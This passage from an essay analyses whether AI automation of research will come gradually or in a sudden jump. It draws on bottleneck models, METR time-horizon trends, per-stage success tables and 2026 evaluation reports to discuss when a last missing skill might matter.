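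The usual reply is that AI can take over a person's work gradually. If science requires 100 tasks and AI can do five of them, people do the other 95. Later AI does 15, then 50, and output rises throughout. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so AI Impacts expects no jump in how well cars navigate.

A simple model shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a project has n steps, one after another, which take a person equally long. AI does a step s times as fast, but only if it has the skill. If AI can do k steps, the project runs

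1 / ((n − k)/n + k/(ns))

times as fast as before. The table gives this figure for a project with 100 steps.

| Steps that AI can do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The last skill multiplies the speed by 1 + (s − 1)/n. If AI is 10 times as fast as people, that factor is only 1.09, so hardly anyone would notice the last skill. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, the last skill makes the whole project 11 times as fast, even though people had been supplying that skill themselves. The reply is strong while AI's speed advantage is smaller than the number of steps, and weakens as that advantage grows. AI Impacts concedes a related exception when a computer is fast but cannot drive safely, because nobody can combine its speed with human steering.

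The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. If an economy consists of writing and construction, making writing 100 times as fast may only double the economy's size, because articles are a poor substitute for buildings. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that the slowest-improving sectors can hold back growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones extended the idea to research, where automating most steps can have a very different effect from automating all of them. The Gradient essay uses these models to argue that AI's effects will be modest while any essential step remains. But the same models allow for a large effect once no essential step is left, if AI is fast enough.

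Tom Davidson has modelled partial automation in more detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports his prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Progress in this model is continuous, but three years is short for a change of that size.

AI research itself now provides some evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that capabilities at Anthropic, where conditions are similar, are advancing about twice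 as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimates that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

A large part of the benefit has thus come before AI can do all the work, as the gap-filling reply predicts. There could still be a further jump when people are no longer needed.

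### One bottleneck after another

Mollick argues that a system works only as well as its worst component, so one weakness can make a task look permanently out of reach. He calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. AI companies concentrate on these problems, and solving one can let the whole system advance at once.

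But removing a bottleneck helps only until the next one limits output. Suppose the four stages of a process can handle 10, 12, 15 and 100 projects a month. Improving the first stage without limit raises output from 10 projects to 12. Similarly, if ten skills had levels spread at random between 0 and 100, the weakest would average about 9 and the second weakest about 18. Under the weakest-skill rule, perfecting the weakest would roughly double the system's performance, but only to about 18. Improving a single skill can bring a system most of the way to 100 only if all its other skills are already at high levels.

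Mollick accepts this and forecasts "many lurches" rather than one. He uses drug discovery to show how bottlenecks move. If AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, researchers still have to recruit and monitor patients for clinical trials, and regulators still have to review the results, and better reasoning does little to shorten either step.

He also describes a task on which AI came very close to replacing people. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The model did about 12 years of work in two days and was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email study authors to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, yet a person still had to deal with them. Full automation was one or two small skills away, and those skills would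 have added little to the gain already made.

### Whether success on long tasks came suddenly

METR's time horizons, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are the best-known measure of how well AI completes tasks with many steps. Human experts attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the average time they take on each task is used as its length. A curve fitted to a model's results then gives the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

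*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. Average success on long tasks has therefore risen fast but fairly steadily, with no single date when long tasks became possible.

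The product rule could produce this trend even if no last missing skill arrives. Suppose an eight-hour task consists of eight equally hard one-hour stages. The table shows what happens as the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Months | Time horizon | Success at one stage | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% | 0.4% |
| 3.6 | 2 hours | 71% | 6% |
| 7.2 | 4 hours | 84% | 25% |
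| 10.8 | 8 hours | 92% | 50% |
| 14.4 | 16 hours | 96% | 71% |
| 18 | 32 hours | 98% | 84% |

Success at the whole task goes from almost never to half the time in under a year, although all eight stages improve together.

Real tasks are more varied than this. METR reports how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. In six attempts at each task, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, it would fail all six attempts at only one task in 64. The tasks it always failed may well have required something it lacked. But six attempts are too few to be sure, because a model with a 10 per cent chance of success fails six times in a row more than half the time.

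Sudden rises on many tasks at different dates can produce a smooth average, so the smooth trend does not refute the missing-skill argument for any particular task. To find out whether performance on individual tasks rises suddenly, evaluators would have to test successive models on the same tasks and score each stage separately.

A sudden rise in the time horizon also doesn't prove that a skill arrived. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The margin of error for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been very small or very large.

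The time-horizon scale can also create jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A system that improves steadily will therefore pass through this range very quickly. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimated overall growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

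Missing data can also make progress look like a jump. Public releases, like widely spaced checkpoints, leave out what happened in between. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at the Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace, but including the company's unreleased models shows a faster rate of progress instead.

### How AI performs on separate parts of research

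Scores for different kinds of work roughly show where gaps remain. OpenAI's November post, also called *Research acceleration*, describes AI's performance across the company's research as a "jagged frontier". Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports some of the results. Without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

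Judgement is another weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

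In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such weaknesses make benchmarks a poor guide to real work. He compares time horizons estimated from general capability scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured internally. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the difference is expected, because METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and reports that performance drops substantially when people grade the whole result instead of using an automatic check.

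A score that drops when reviewers consider the whole result is equally consistent with a missing skill, such as judgement, and with many small failures that automatic checks overlook. None of these evaluations follows one project from stage to stage, so they identify weak areas but don't show whether an AI can complete a whole project as soon as it masters the last remaining stage.

### Automating a research project from start to finish

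In a hypothetical machine-learning project, an AI has to choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the results. The project succeeds if independent researchers find the result useful and nobody helped the AI. Some of the four checks from the graph theorems fit this example better than others.

Researchers can partly test whether each skill is necessary. An agent that cannot write or run code will not finish the experiment. Good judgement in choosing a question is less clearly necessary, because a fast agent could try thousands of questions and keep the best result, if it can recognise it. Which skills are necessary also depends on how a forecast defines full automation. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers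 than the world's best human researchers without AI. A system could meet that standard with one skill still below human level if its other strengths made up for it.

Evaluators can also measure whether the remaining gaps are few and separate among the skills they have listed, but no test can show that the list is complete. The available scores suggest that AI is weak at more than one part of research. Some of these weaknesses may have the same cause, which is that it is hard to train AI on work that nobody can check quickly. If so, one advance in training methods could remove them together, causing a real jump even though no single skill was the last one missing.

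To check whether the rest of the system works once the gap is closed, researchers could have an expert do one stage of a project and the AI do the rest. Suppose the project has five stages, and the AI succeeds at four of them 99 per cent of the time but always fails at the fifth. If the expert does the fifth, success on the whole project rises from zero to 96 per cent, which would support the missing-skill forecast. If the AI instead succeeds at each stage 90 per cent of the time, the expert's help raises the overall rate only from 59 to 66 per cent. Researchers could run this comparison now on short projects with clear results. It would be slow and expensive for projects that take months, and the AI's success at later stages might depend on how well the expert did the earlier one.

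The last check, that skills arrive in close to random order, fails. Developers choose what to improve, and they favour weaknesses that show up in tests. Developers who train for a list of tested skills could complete the list long before the system can carry out a whole project, just as the min-degree process removes every isolated vertex well before it connects the graph. No one can rerun the history of AI to see how often the last skill and the full capability arrive together. The few companies developing frontier models use similar methods, so their efforts are not independent trials.

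The companies' own records could settle more than public benchmarks can, because they include unreleased models and real projects. Mowshowitz reports that METR concluded it saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many obstacles remain or whether any one of them is holding back the rest.
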